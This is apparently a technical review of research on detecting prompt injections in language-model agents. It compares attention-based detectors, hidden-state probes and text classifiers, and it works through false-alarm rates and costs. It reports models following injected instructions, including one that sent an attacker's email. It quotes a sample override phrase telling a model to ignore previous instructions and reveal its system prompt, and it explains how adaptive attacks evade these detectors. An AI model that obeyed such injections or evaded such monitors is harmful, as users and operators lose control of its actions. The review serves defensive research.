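The hidden-state classifier had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.99 when its training and test data came from the same benchmark, but it averaged 0.58 on other benchmarks, which is close to guessing. Kawasaki and Lee suggest two reasons. First, a hidden state has several times as many entries as the model has heads, so the classifier has more parameters to fit to the same few examples. Second, hidden states carry more information about particular words, which a classifier can learn instead of a general sign of injection. Attention weights show where information comes from but contain little about its content.

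The comparison is somewhat unfair to hidden states, because the classifier used only the model's last layer. Researchers often search for the layer that works best for this kind of detector. Gupta and Tembey did this for one such detector and chose layer 24 of 40 in Qwen3.6 and layer 20 of 30 in Gemma 4. A classifier on a middle layer might have transferred better.

A classifier can also score well in agent tests without detecting the injection itself. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined hidden-state classifiers for multi-step agents, for which earlier work had reported AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. Simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position of the current step, reached 0.91 to 0.98 on their own. The standard tests compared the moment of an injection with other moments in the same attacked run, so a classifier could succeed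 by learning when injections tend to occur. A fairer test includes the same moment from a clean run of the same task.

Classifiers that read only the text also transfer poorly between benchmarks. Liu tested 15 of them, each with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Another detector, Prismor, caught 72% of injections in AgentDojo and 15% in τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

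However, a text classifier from Horizon-Labs caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Its developers had trained it on agent-style inputs, and Liu's search found no overlap with any of the benchmarks. Detecting 82% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate implies an AUROC of at least 0.81 (0.99 × 0.82), well above AttnDA's 0.65 on AgentDojo after training on other benchmarks. The two studies used different samples, but the gap suggests that broad training on agent inputs can transfer and that no attention-based detector has yet had enough of it.

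### Trained attention detectors

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger training set and addressed a case that AgentDojo largely leaves out, in which harmless tool results contain instructions. For example, a grammar tool might tell a writing assistant to simplify long sentences, and the assistant should do so. AlignSentinel therefore sorts tool results into three classes: those whose instructions conflict with the user's task, those whose instructions support it, and those without instructions.

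The tracker uses only the attention of the prompt's last token. AlignSentinel instead uses the attention that every token of the tool result $x$ gives to every token of the user's request $s$. The simpler of its two versions averages these weights for each head and passes the averages to a small neural network:

$$\bar z^{\,l,h}=\frac{1}{|x|\,|s|}\sum_{i\in x}\sum_{j\in s}\alpha_{ij}^{l,h}$$

Text that conflicts with the request tends to give it less attention. The other version processes each pair of tokens before averaging, so a few unusual pairs don't disappear in the average.

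Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write tool results for 80 imaginary agents in eight fields, such as shopping and messaging. When attacks were injected into the tool results on Qwen3 8B, the tracker's false-alarm rate ranged from 1% to 15% depending on the field, and it missed between 1% and 49% of attacks. It missed the most in messaging, where it hardly ever raised a false alarm, so a different threshold might have helped. AlignSentinel's average error rates were at most 5% on each of three models. When trained on four fields and tested on the other four, it had a false-alarm rate of at most 8% and missed at most 4% of attacks.

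Those fields all belong to one generated benchmark, so moving between them is easier than moving from deepset to AgentDojo. AlignSentinel also made almost no errors on the tool-use part of IHEval, which is better evidence because another group built that benchmark. But Jia and colleagues didn't test AlignSentinel on AgentDojo, and dilution in long tool results could still cause errors.

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Rennervate, a detector that judges each token of the data separately. It uses the attention each token receives from up to 32 tokens of the model's reply, so the model has to start replying before Rennervate can check the data. If more than five suspicious tokens occur in a row, Rennervate raises an alarm, and it can delete them so that the agent can continue with the user's task. Trained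 on 100,000 examples, it classified 99.4% of test inputs correctly on Llama 3 8B, compared with 83.2% for the tracker. Deleting the suspicious tokens cut the success rate of attacks on that model from 60.8% to 0.2%.

Those injections were simple questions, such as a request to name the first month of the year, placed in texts for ordinary language tasks. When Zhong and colleagues tested five combinations of unfamiliar tasks, accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%, depending on the model and the tasks. They didn't test Rennervate on multi-step agent runs either.

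The models in Kawasaki and Lee's study date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters. For newer models, the closest evidence is Gupta and Tembey's test of the tracker on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, which used a single block of external content instead of a series of tool calls. The test also revealed that only 10 of Qwen3.6's 40 layers use full attention, which is a practical obstacle because a detector has far fewer heads to choose from than you would expect from the model's size.

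## Telling an injection that is present from one that succeeds

Kawasaki and Lee scored each detector on whether it detected an injection in a tool result. But an injection harms the user only if the model follows it, and most injections fail. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, ran eight open models on AgentDojo. Among runs in which the model had read an injection, the attack succeeded in 24.1% with Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, but in only 1.5% with Kimi-K3 and 0.4% with GLM-5.2, two very large models from 2026.

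GLM-5.2 also completed the user's task in 87% of those runs. An operator who stopped every run that contained an injection would stop about 250 runs to prevent one successful attack, and most of those runs would have ended well. The attacks followed six fixed templates, so a skilled attacker would probably succeed more often. Even so, an alarm on every injection can prevent a lot of work that the model would have done correctly.

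Qin and colleagues designed BASIS to block only the injections that would work. Like Attention Tracker, it uses attention weights, but it predicts separately whether the data contains an injection and whether the model will follow it.

### One ratio and two probes

BASIS starts with the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to everything before it. For each head $h$ in layer $l$, it adds up the share $a$ that goes to the instruction and the share $d$ that goes to the data. The *attention competition ratio* is the instruction's part of the two:

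$$\rho_{l,h}=\frac{a}{a+d}$$

The ratio is near 1 when the head attends mostly to the instruction and near 0 when it attends mostly to the data. BASIS uses the same ratio as the tracker's public code, which leaves out structural tokens, but adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

The ratio is also more sensitive in heads that give more attention to structural tokens. If a share $\delta$ of a head's attention moves from the instruction to the data, the ratio falls by $\delta/(a+d)$. A shift of 0.01 lowers the ratio by 0.02 in a head that gives half its attention to structural tokens, but by 0.10 in a head that gives them 90%. Random fluctuations grow by the same factor, so the ratio can be noisy in heads with strong sinks.

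The exact formula made little difference. Qin and colleagues tried five alternatives on reading comprehension with Qwen3-8B, including the instruction's raw share of attention, and the AUROC for predicting success stayed between 0.947 and 0.953. They trained the probes separately for each model and task, so the sink may have varied too little between prompts to make the predictions worse. Excluding the sink might matter more for a detector that handles many kinds of prompts.

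Both probes are logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the ratios into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=b+\sum_{l,h}w_{l,h}\,\rho_{l,h}$$

Training sets the weights $w_{l,h}$ and the constant $b$, with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. The *existence probe* is trained on clean and attacked inputs, and estimates the probability that an injection is present. The *breach probe* is trained only on attacked inputs, and estimates the probability that the model will follow the injection. To label the breach probe's training data, the developer must run the model once on each attacked input and check the reply. In use, BASIS calculates both probabilities before the reply begins.

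BASIS rejects an input only if the probability that an injection is present and the probability that it succeeds both exceed their thresholds. If both thresholds are 0.5, an email that scores 0.99 for presence and 0.10 for success passes, because it probably contains an injection that won't work. An email that scores 0.02 for presence passes regardless of its success score. The presence check is needed because the breach probe, which produces the success score, was never trained on clean inputs, so its scores for them mean little.

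### How well BASIS predicts success

Qin and colleagues tested six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four tasks: sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. Each injection was an instruction to output only a fixed phrase, such as "purple elephant dancing", which made it easy to check automatically whether an attack had worked.

The existence probe and Attention Tracker both had an AUROC of 1.000 for every model and task. Probes trained on one of the six attack types also detected the other five perfectly. But the test was easy because every attack ended with the same sentence forbidding any other output, and the clean texts were ordinary material such as news articles, which rarely contain instructions. When Kawasaki and Lee used longer, messier data from AgentDojo, Attention Tracker was barely better than guessing.

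Predicting whether an injection will succeed is harder than detecting it. When Qin and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones, the breach probe had an average AUROC of 0.953, while the existence probe reached only 0.707. A detector can therefore identify an injection with near certainty without reliably predicting whether it will work.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification, with 500 attacks on each of six prompt templates. Each template adds one feature to the template above it:

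| Template | Attacks that fail without a defence | Failed attacks that BASIS rejects | Successful attacks that BASIS misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and data in one user message | 322 | 12.4% | 8 of 178 |
| Task in the system prompt | 235 | 8.9% | 19 of 265 |
| Tags around the data | 457 | 9.2% | 9 of 43 |
| A cue for the answer after the data | 450 | 6.2% | 6 of 50 |
| Task repeated after the data | 500 | 0.2% | None succeeded |
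| Warning to ignore instructions in the data | 500 | 0.0% | None succeeded |

Even with the weakest template, 322 of the 500 attacks failed. Detectors that only look for an injection rejected 86% to 100% of these failed attacks, while BASIS rejected at most 12.4%.

The breach probe was trained on all six templates, so it could have gained some accuracy by recognising the template. That can't explain the result in the first row, where every attack uses the same template. There, BASIS caught 170 of the 178 successful attacks and rejected 40 of the 322 failed ones.

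Qin and colleagues report the successful attacks that BASIS missed as a share of all attacks, which makes misses look rarer when few attacks succeed. With tags around the data, 1.8% of attacks succeeded and got past BASIS. But only 43 attacks succeeded, so BASIS missed about a fifth of them.

Sentiment classification was also the task on which BASIS did best. Across all tasks and models, BASIS caught 93.2% of successful attacks and rejected 18.4% of failed ones. The hardest combination was translation with Qwen3-32B, where the AUROC for separating successful attacks from failed ones was 0.851. With the strongest template, 190 of 500 attacks worked. BASIS missed 50 of those and rejected 38% of the attacks that would have failed.

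In some settings, most attacks succeed. When Qwen3-32B summarised news articles with the weakest template, 499 of 500 injections succeeded. A detector that blocked every injection there would have needlessly blocked only one.

The second probe may not be necessary. Qin and colleagues also trained a single probe on clean and attacked inputs together, with successful attacks as the only positive examples. Its AUROC was 0.949, compared with 0.953 for the two probes, and it rejected 18.7% of failed attacks, compared with 18.4%. The large improvement over the existence probe therefore comes mainly from training on what the model did, and splitting the prediction in two adds little.

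### Testing the prompt before deployment

Qin and colleagues also use the breach probe to score whole prompt templates. They average the probe's predictions over many attacks and subtract the result from 1, so a high score means that most attacks should fail. Across 144 combinations of model, task and template, the score had a rank correlation of −0.99 with the actual attack success rate.

That correlation is impressive but not very useful yet, because the probe's training data included attacks against the same six templates. A developer who has already labelled the model's replies could just count the successful attacks. The score would save work if it also ranked new templates correctly, and testing that would require templates the probe hadn't trained on.

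Moving the task to the system prompt often made the model *more* vulnerable, as it did in the table. The template that repeated the task after the data and added a warning helped most consistently, usually cutting the attack success rate by 30 to 70 percentage points compared with the weakest template. The average robustness score rose from 0.21 to 0.84 for Qwen3-32B but only from 0.42 to 0.52 for Qwen3-0.6B, perhaps because a model that is better at following instructions follows both injections and warnings more readily.

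A stronger template is therefore worth trying before a detector. On sentiment classification, it left Qwen3-8B with no successful attacks for BASIS to catch.

### Few heads for presence, many for success

The two probes rely on largely different attention heads. For Qwen3-8B, the existence probe uses about 10 heads per task, mostly with negative weights, so a lower competition ratio makes the probe more likely to report an injection. The breach probe typically uses 100 to 300 heads, with similar numbers of positive and negative weights, and its weights are nearly unrelated to those of the existence probe.

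The two probes also tend to select heads in different parts of the network. When Mistral-Nemo summarised articles, the existence probe selected seven heads, mostly in shallow layers, and the breach probe selected 149, mostly in middle and deep layers. One possible explanation is that early heads respond to text that looks like a command, while the model's response to the command depends on many later heads. This would also explain why Attention Tracker, which selects some heads in the first few layers, can detect injections that the model ignores.

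Part of this contrast comes from the training method, though. Qin and colleagues set the penalty on weights 60 times higher for the existence probe, which forces it to use fewer heads. They chose this setting because the existence probe remained perfect with very few heads, whereas the breach probe gradually got worse as it lost heads. This suggests that detecting a successful injection takes more heads than detecting the presence of one. The exact numbers of heads are not very informative, because if dozens of heads can each reveal an injection, the penalty will keep a handful and discard the rest.

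Qin and colleagues also call heads with negative breach weights "hijacked" and those with positive weights "conflict-aware". These names go beyond the evidence, since in a regression with hundreds of related inputs, a head can get a positive weight just because it corrects for another head. To show that a head affects whether the model follows an injection, researchers would have to change the head's attention and see whether the reply changes.

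### Which detectors respond to successful attacks

Gupta and Tembey provide a more independent test of the difference between presence and success. They applied five detectors to the same prompts on two newer models and calculated the AUROC twice, once for successful attacks and once for failed ones, against the same 1,000 harmless inputs. None of the detectors was trained on whether attacks succeeded.

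Besides Attention Tracker, they tested four methods that read hidden states. The role probe, based on Ye and colleagues' work, measures how much the model's hidden states for the external text resemble those for a system prompt. The exposure probe, from Dong and colleagues, estimates whether the latest tool result contains an injection. PIShield uses the last token's hidden state to separate clean prompts from injected ones. The J-lens translates hidden states into words the model may go on to use, and a classifier then checks for words such as "injection" and "fraud".

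| Detector | Qwen3.6, successful | Qwen3.6, failed | Gemma 4, successful | Gemma 4, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five detectors at detecting successful attacks on both models, though its overall AUROC was mediocre. PIShield was the best at detecting failed attacks. On Gemma 4, PIShield's overall AUROC was 0.935 and Attention Tracker's was 0.707, so an operator who compared only these figures would choose PIShield, even though it is worse at detecting the attacks that do harm.

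One plausible reason is that blatant attacks are easy both to recognise and to refuse. One of the failed attacks told Qwen3.6 to ignore all previous instructions, enter "unrestricted expert mode" and reveal its system prompt. A subtler request may be harder to recognise as an attack but influence the reply more.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and the J-lens detect failed attacks better than successful ones because they pick up signs of an injection rather than signs of its influence. The exposure probe doesn't fit this explanation well. It also learned to detect whether an injection was present and also reads the model's state just before the reply, but it did better on successful attacks.

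Differences in wording may also explain part of the pattern. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with improved versions that add text claiming authority for the injected instruction. These improved versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma 4 but only 7% of those on Qwen3.6. The tracker's advantage on successful attacks was about 0.25 on both models, so the added text is unlikely to be the main cause.

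### Where a hidden state controls the reply

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point in the network where changing the model's internal state changes whether it obeys an injection. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B played a customer service agent for an invented company and received 300 attacks telling it to abandon that role. It complied with 28% of them.

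The researchers recorded the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer. They averaged these vectors over the attacks that the model had resisted, which gave one average $\mu_{\text{res}}^{(\ell)}$ for each layer $\ell$. They then repeated the attacks that had worked, but replaced the last token's vector at one layer with that layer's average:

$$h^{(\ell)}_{\text{last}}\;\leftarrow\;\mu^{(\ell)}_{\text{res}}$$

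After the replacement, the model continued as usual. The *flip rate* is the share of these attacks that the model now resisted. In further tests, they replaced only the output of the layer's attention or only the output of its feed-forward network:

| Layer (of 36) | Whole hidden state | Attention output only | Feed-forward output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
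| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% |

Classifiers could tell attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first. But changing the hidden state had little effect until well past the middle of the network. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model represents the attack in its early layers, while later layers determine whether it follows the attack.

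The early layers may matter more than this suggests. A replacement at layer 8 changes only the last token's vector, and that token can attend to the attacker's text again in the 28 layers that follow. The low flip rate shows that the last token's vector doesn't yet contain the information that determines the reply, but the vectors of other tokens may already contain it.

A high flip rate in the final layer is also unsurprising, because the last token's vector there directly determines the first word of the reply. On attacks from the BIPIA benchmark, random vectors of matching size flipped as many replies at layer 36 as the average vector from resisted attacks did. At layer 24, the average vector flipped 70% of replies, while the random vectors flipped 13%. Layer 24 is therefore the clearest place to intervene, although the decision probably develops over several earlier layers.

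The change also needs only a few directions. Wen and colleagues projected the replacement at layer 24 onto eight directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions and still flipped 81.0% of replies. This suggests that a small, simple probe could read the relevant information.

Another experiment used prompts that the model obeyed on some runs and resisted on others. It resisted 57% of the time without any change, 93% with the average from resisted attacks and 54% with the average from successful ones. Since the prompts were the same, differences in wording can't explain the effect.

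These prompts also limit what a detector such as BASIS can achieve. If the same attack sometimes works and sometimes fails, nothing computed before the reply can predict the outcome with certainty. Qin and colleagues labelled each attack from a single reply, so some of their labels may partly reflect chance.

### What a hidden state contains that attention weights don't

At layer 24, replacing the attention output flipped 21.4% of replies, and replacing the whole hidden state flipped 90.5%. So most of the information was already in the last token's vector when it reached that layer. Attention in earlier layers must have brought it there, and feed-forward networks then transformed it.

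An activation probe reads what has accumulated in the hidden state, including the content that attention weights leave out. An injected command and a harmless paragraph could receive the same attention weight but change the hidden state in completely different ways. But the hidden state doesn't show which text its contents came from, whereas attention weights can at least separate the user's instruction from the email.

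Wen and colleagues tested such a probe on attacks and on 100 harmless questions written to use the vocabulary of injections. Its AUROC was 0.993 at layer 24, compared with 0.888 at layer 1 and 0.892 at layer 36. Protect AI's text classifier reached 0.709. The layer 24 probe also caught every attack whose letters had been swapped for similar-looking numbers, while the layer 1 probe caught 13.3% of them.

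Wen and colleagues trained their probe to separate attacks from harmless questions, and the model had resisted most of those attacks. The 0.993 therefore measures how well the probe detects the *presence* of an attack, though they take it as evidence that layer 24 represents the decision to comply. An operator who blocked every input the probe flagged would have the problem that BASIS tries to solve.

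Attempts to separate successful from failed attacks in agents gave much weaker results. With Mistral 7B, a probe for presence had an AUROC of 1.00, but probes for success reached at most 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.54 on AgentDojo. These figures come from only 62 and 24 runs, respectively. Replacing the hidden state of a single token worked no better than inserting a random vector. An agent writes many tokens before it calls a tool, so its decision may depend on several of them.

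Dong and colleagues had far more data and got better results. They trained probes on some AgentDojo environments, attack templates and system prompts, then tested them on others. For Qwen3-8B, AUROCs were 0.959 to 0.976 for detecting an injection in the latest tool result and 0.825 to 0.891 for predicting whether an attack would eventually succeed. Success can therefore be partly predicted in agents too, but less accurately than presence can be detected.

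They also examined what Qwen3-8B wrote in its reasoning after reading an injection. They chose 634 steps at which the exposure probe had correctly raised an alarm, all from especially difficult settings, and had another model classify them. In 30.9% of these steps, the reasoning didn't mention any risk. In 47.0%, it mentioned the risk, but the model still didn't respond safely. The model both identified the risk and avoided the attacker's task in only 22.1%.

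Experiments on base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants, also separate an injection's presence from its success. A simple probe detected injections in the base version of Qwen3-8B with an AUROC of 0.964. Wen and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-4B complied with 65% of attacks and the assistant version with 28%, although injections were equally easy to detect in both. Later training changed how often the model obeyed but apparently had little effect on the signal that an injection was present.

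Most of the evidence that a late layer controls compliance comes from models that use all their parameters for each token and answer without reasoning first. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, the highest flip rate was 21%. In a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, it was 6%, barely above the 4% for random vectors. Many current models reason or use mixtures of experts, so a probe at a single layer and position may miss much of what determines their behaviour.

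### Results under adaptive attack

Both detectors became much weaker when the attacks took them into account.

Qin and colleagues tested BASIS on sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B and one fairly strong template. With ordinary attacks, 0.6% of all attempts both succeeded and got past BASIS. In the worst of four adaptive tests, 24% did. Of the 50 attacks in that test, 45 would have worked without a defence, and BASIS stopped 33 of those 45. In the other three adaptive tests, it stopped every attack that would have worked.

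Each test used only 50 attacks, so these rates are imprecise. The true rate for the 24% result could plausibly be from 14% to 37%, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The tests also covered only one model, one task and one template.

The hidden-state probe of Wen and colleagues detected every ordinary attack at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 48% of adaptive attacks. The same adaptive attacks hardly affected Protect AI's text classifier, which detected 62.5% of ordinary attacks and 60% of adaptive ones.

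Dong and colleagues report much better results, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on attacks adjusted to two of their models. But they acknowledge that these attacks were adjusted only to the model and not to the probe, so the probe could still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

Neither detector is safe to use alone against an informed attacker, and how an operator combines detectors also matters. BASIS rejects an input only if both of its probes flag it. This reduces unnecessary rejections, but an attacker can get through by deceiving either probe. In the worst case, deceiving the breach probe was enough.

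An operator could instead raise an alarm if *either* of two detectors fires. Suppose the hidden-state probe catches 48% of adaptive attacks, the text classifier catches 60%, and their misses are independent. Together they would catch $1-0.52\times0.40$, or about 79%. But if each has a false-positive rate of 5%, the combined rate could approach 10%. Also, the attacks in this test were adapted to only one of the two detectors, and an attacker who knew about both could adapt to both.

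### A warning instead of a refusal

Predicting whether an injection will succeed matters most when an alarm ends the user's task. With a milder response, a detector can react to every injection with little disruption. Dong and colleagues tested this approach with their exposure probe. When the probe detects an injection, software inserts a short note at the start of the model's reasoning that the tool result may contain an injected task and that the model must continue with the user's original request.

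On the hardest AgentDojo settings, the defence cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% with Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero with Qwen3.5-27B. On harmless runs, Qwen3.5-27B completed 89.7% of tasks with the defence and 92.4% without it. It completed only 82.4% when the software inserted the warning at every step instead of only at the steps the probe selected.

Some models may not need the probe. A fixed reminder attached to every tool result cut the attack success rate on Qwen3.5-27B to 0.1%, and the model still completed 89.0% of harmless tasks. With the same reminder, attacks on Qwen3-8B still succeeded 18.2% of the time, so the probe and its warning made a large difference for that model.

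The warning doesn't always stop the attack, even when the probe triggers it. In one failure, the user had asked for a French restaurant in Paris open on Sundays. Qwen3-8B's reasoning began with the warning, restated the user's request and chose a suitable restaurant. The model then sent the email the attacker had asked for.

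## False alarms and running costs in real use

An unnecessary warning disrupts an agent's work only a little, while blocking a harmless email or stopping a harmless task disrupts it more. The number of such errors an operator has to deal with depends on where the threshold is set and how rare attacks are, neither of which AUROC takes into account.

### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 contains an injection, and the detector performs as Attention Tracker did in the more sensitive of its two DeepMind tests, where it detected 69% of one type of attack with a false-positive rate of 10%. Out of a million inputs, 100 contain injections, and the detector flags 69 of them. It also flags 99,990 of the 999,900 harmless inputs, so only about 1 alarm in 1,450 is real.

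In general, if a share $\pi$ of all inputs contains an injection, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. The 10% in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* was the highest rate for any single harmless email, so the average may have been lower. But even at 1%, there would be 9,999 false alarms for 69 real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.007%, or one harmless input in 14,500.

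A small test can't establish a false-alarm rate as low as 0.007%. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless inputs, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. Confirming the lower rate would therefore take about 43,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms.

The share of inputs that contain an attack also varies by application. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, this share is close to 1% for job applicants' résumés and lower for web pages. At 1%, the same detector would catch 6,900 attacks and raise 99,000 false alarms per million inputs, so about 1 alarm in 15 would be real.

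Data from a deployed browser agent suggest that such ratios occur. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pages the agent read over about a year. The agent's injection classifier had flagged some 603,000 of them, and the researchers added about 550,000 that matched suspicious text patterns. Three language models voted on the 1.09 million pages that remained after duplicates were removed, and found an injection in only 58,036. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, they would be at most about 11% of the pages it flagged. The three models may have missed some injections, and the operator may have chosen a sensitive setting.

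### Fifty chances of a false alarm

A detector that checks every tool result an agent receives has many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. With a false-positive rate of 1% per step and independent errors, a harmless task of 50 steps sets off at least one alarm with probability $1-0.99^{50}$, or 39%. At 10% per step, an alarm is almost certain (99.5%). Keeping the risk for the whole task at 1% would require a rate of about 0.02% per step.

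False alarms within a task are probably not independent. If the detector wrongly flags one page of a website, it may wrongly flag the next one too. The false alarms are then concentrated in fewer tasks, with several in each. If the false alarm rate is 1% at each of 50 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is between 1% and 50%, depending on how the errors at different steps are related.

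Such rates make it impractical to block every suspicious input, but a detector can serve as a cheap first filter that sends them to a slower second check. Checking 1,000 web pages cost between \$18.95 and \$180.61 with the leading models that Chen and colleagues tested as detectors. At the lowest price, checking all million inputs would cost \$18,950, and checking only the 100,059 flagged inputs would cost about \$1,900. If the second check wrongly flags 4% of harmless inputs and its errors are independent of the first detector's, around 4,000 false alarms would remain. However, the 31 injections that the first filter missed would not reach the second check.

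### Thresholds that don't carry over

Developers usually set the threshold on one collection of harmless text and then apply it to others. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested how well this works. He chose each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in the deepset collection, then kept that threshold for other harmless texts. The detectors were Protect AI's classifier, two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and a general chat model that he asked whether a text contained an injection:

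| Detector | deepset prompts | Harmless prompts from a jailbreak collection | Emails and tables | Prompts with trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 1.0% | 1.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 1.0% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 1.0% | 19.6% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as judge | 1.0% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A developer who tested Protect AI's classifier only on the first two collections would have expected about one false alarm per hundred inputs, but would have got 40 per hundred on emails and tables.

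A badly set threshold can also make a detector miss attacks. For one group of injections in documents, which told the model to do things like encode or translate its answer, the Qwen judge had an AUROC of 0.909, so its scores separated attacks from harmless documents fairly well. But its fixed threshold was too strict for documents, and it missed 80.5% of the attacks while flagging only 0.1% of harmless documents.

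Biswas's main finding is that detectors give the attacks they miss a very high probability of being harmless, at least 99% on average for the three classifiers. Much of this follows from the low thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. An attack counts as missed only if its score is below the threshold, so the average couldn't have been lower than about 97%.

DeepMind's results with ShieldGemma, a Google model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, vary even more. On authentic emails, with Gemma 2 as the chat model, a ShieldGemma classifier raised no false alarms. In an earlier experiment, the DeepMind team combined 1,000 harmless spam emails with 10 prompts each and had Gemini summarise them. The classifier flagged 31.1% of these cases when Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the summaries and 82.1% when Gemini 1.5 Flash did. The team thinks spam resembles the material ShieldGemma learned to flag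 in training. Both models summarised the same emails, so the difference probably comes from their replies, which the classifier also checked.

Asking Gemini whether a text contained an injection worked much better on the same spam, with false-positive rates of 0% for Flash and 2% for Pro. This check also caught over 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded. But when the team later optimised attacks against this defence on Gemini 2.0, the most successful worked between 26% and 66% of the time.

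The strongest defence in these experiments was a classifier that saw only the user's request and the model's proposed action, not the email, and judged whether the action plausibly followed from the request. Sending an email, for example, is not a plausible response to a request for a summary. Even adapted attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. But the team didn't measure how often the classifier would reject legitimate actions that appear unrelated to the request.

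### Harmless twins of attacked pages

BrowseSafe++ makes the comparison stricter by giving each attacked web page a harmless twin, with the same content except for the injection. The table shows results for pages in HTML. The detection rates follow from the accuracies that Chen and colleagues report, and the last column assumes that 1 page in 10,000 contains an attack:

| Detector | Harmless pages flagged | Attacked pages caught | False alarms per real one |
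|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | 98% | 140 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | 80% | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | 97% | 1,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.3% | 99% | 2,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 98% | 6,800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 11% | 1,300 |

The researchers trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model with 0.8 billion parameters, on such pairs. It did better than much larger models that were given only a written prompt, and it cost about \$0.18 per 1,000 pages. But it had the advantage of training on pages from the same benchmark. Converting the test pages from HTML to Markdown, a plainer text format, raised its false-positive rate from 1.4% to 7.4%. The harmless twins also come from pages where somebody had placed an injection, so they may differ from the pages people ordinarily browse.

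Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same false-positive rate as BrowseSafe-Guard, but only because it rarely flagged anything. In the AlignSentinel study by Jia and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on tool results in any of the eight fields, but it missed 70% to 100% of the attacks.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter detects gibberish, such as a GCG suffix, by how improbable a language model finds it. For a stretch of $w$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_w$, it calculates

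$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=1}^{w}\log p(u_t\mid \text{earlier tokens})\Big)$$

and flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold. It needs little extra computation, because a model can calculate these probabilities as it processes the text.

With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless emails, the DeepMind team's filter caught 75% of the unreadable triggers aimed at Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% of those aimed at Pro. It caught none of the triggers from two other search methods, which produce fluent sentences.

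An average detection rate is a poor guide to safety, even for unreadable triggers, because an attacker can try many triggers and keep one that evades detection. In a later test on Gemini 2.0, the best unreadable trigger succeeded 97.8% of the time with a filter in place, even though the attacker hadn't adapted it to the filter.

The 1% figure applies only to emails like those the team used to set the threshold. Program code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to have high perplexity, so the team expects more false alarms on them but didn't measure how many. A coding assistant would need its own threshold because it processes such material constantly.

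### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Text classifiers have the opposite weakness. They learn which words are common in attacks and may flag any text that contains them. *InjecGuard* (2024) calls this "over-defense" and measures it with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections, such as "ignore". Protect AI's classifier gave that word so much of its own attention that it labelled a harmless sentence malicious. PIGuard, one of the text classifiers that Liu tested on AgentDojo, came from the same project.

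More trigger words can cause more false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guardrail Granite flagged 1.8% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%. ShieldGemma, which had flagged so much harmless spam, raised no false alarms on these prompts. Granite's increase amounts to only 10 additional false alarms, because there were just 113 prompts for each number of trigger words.

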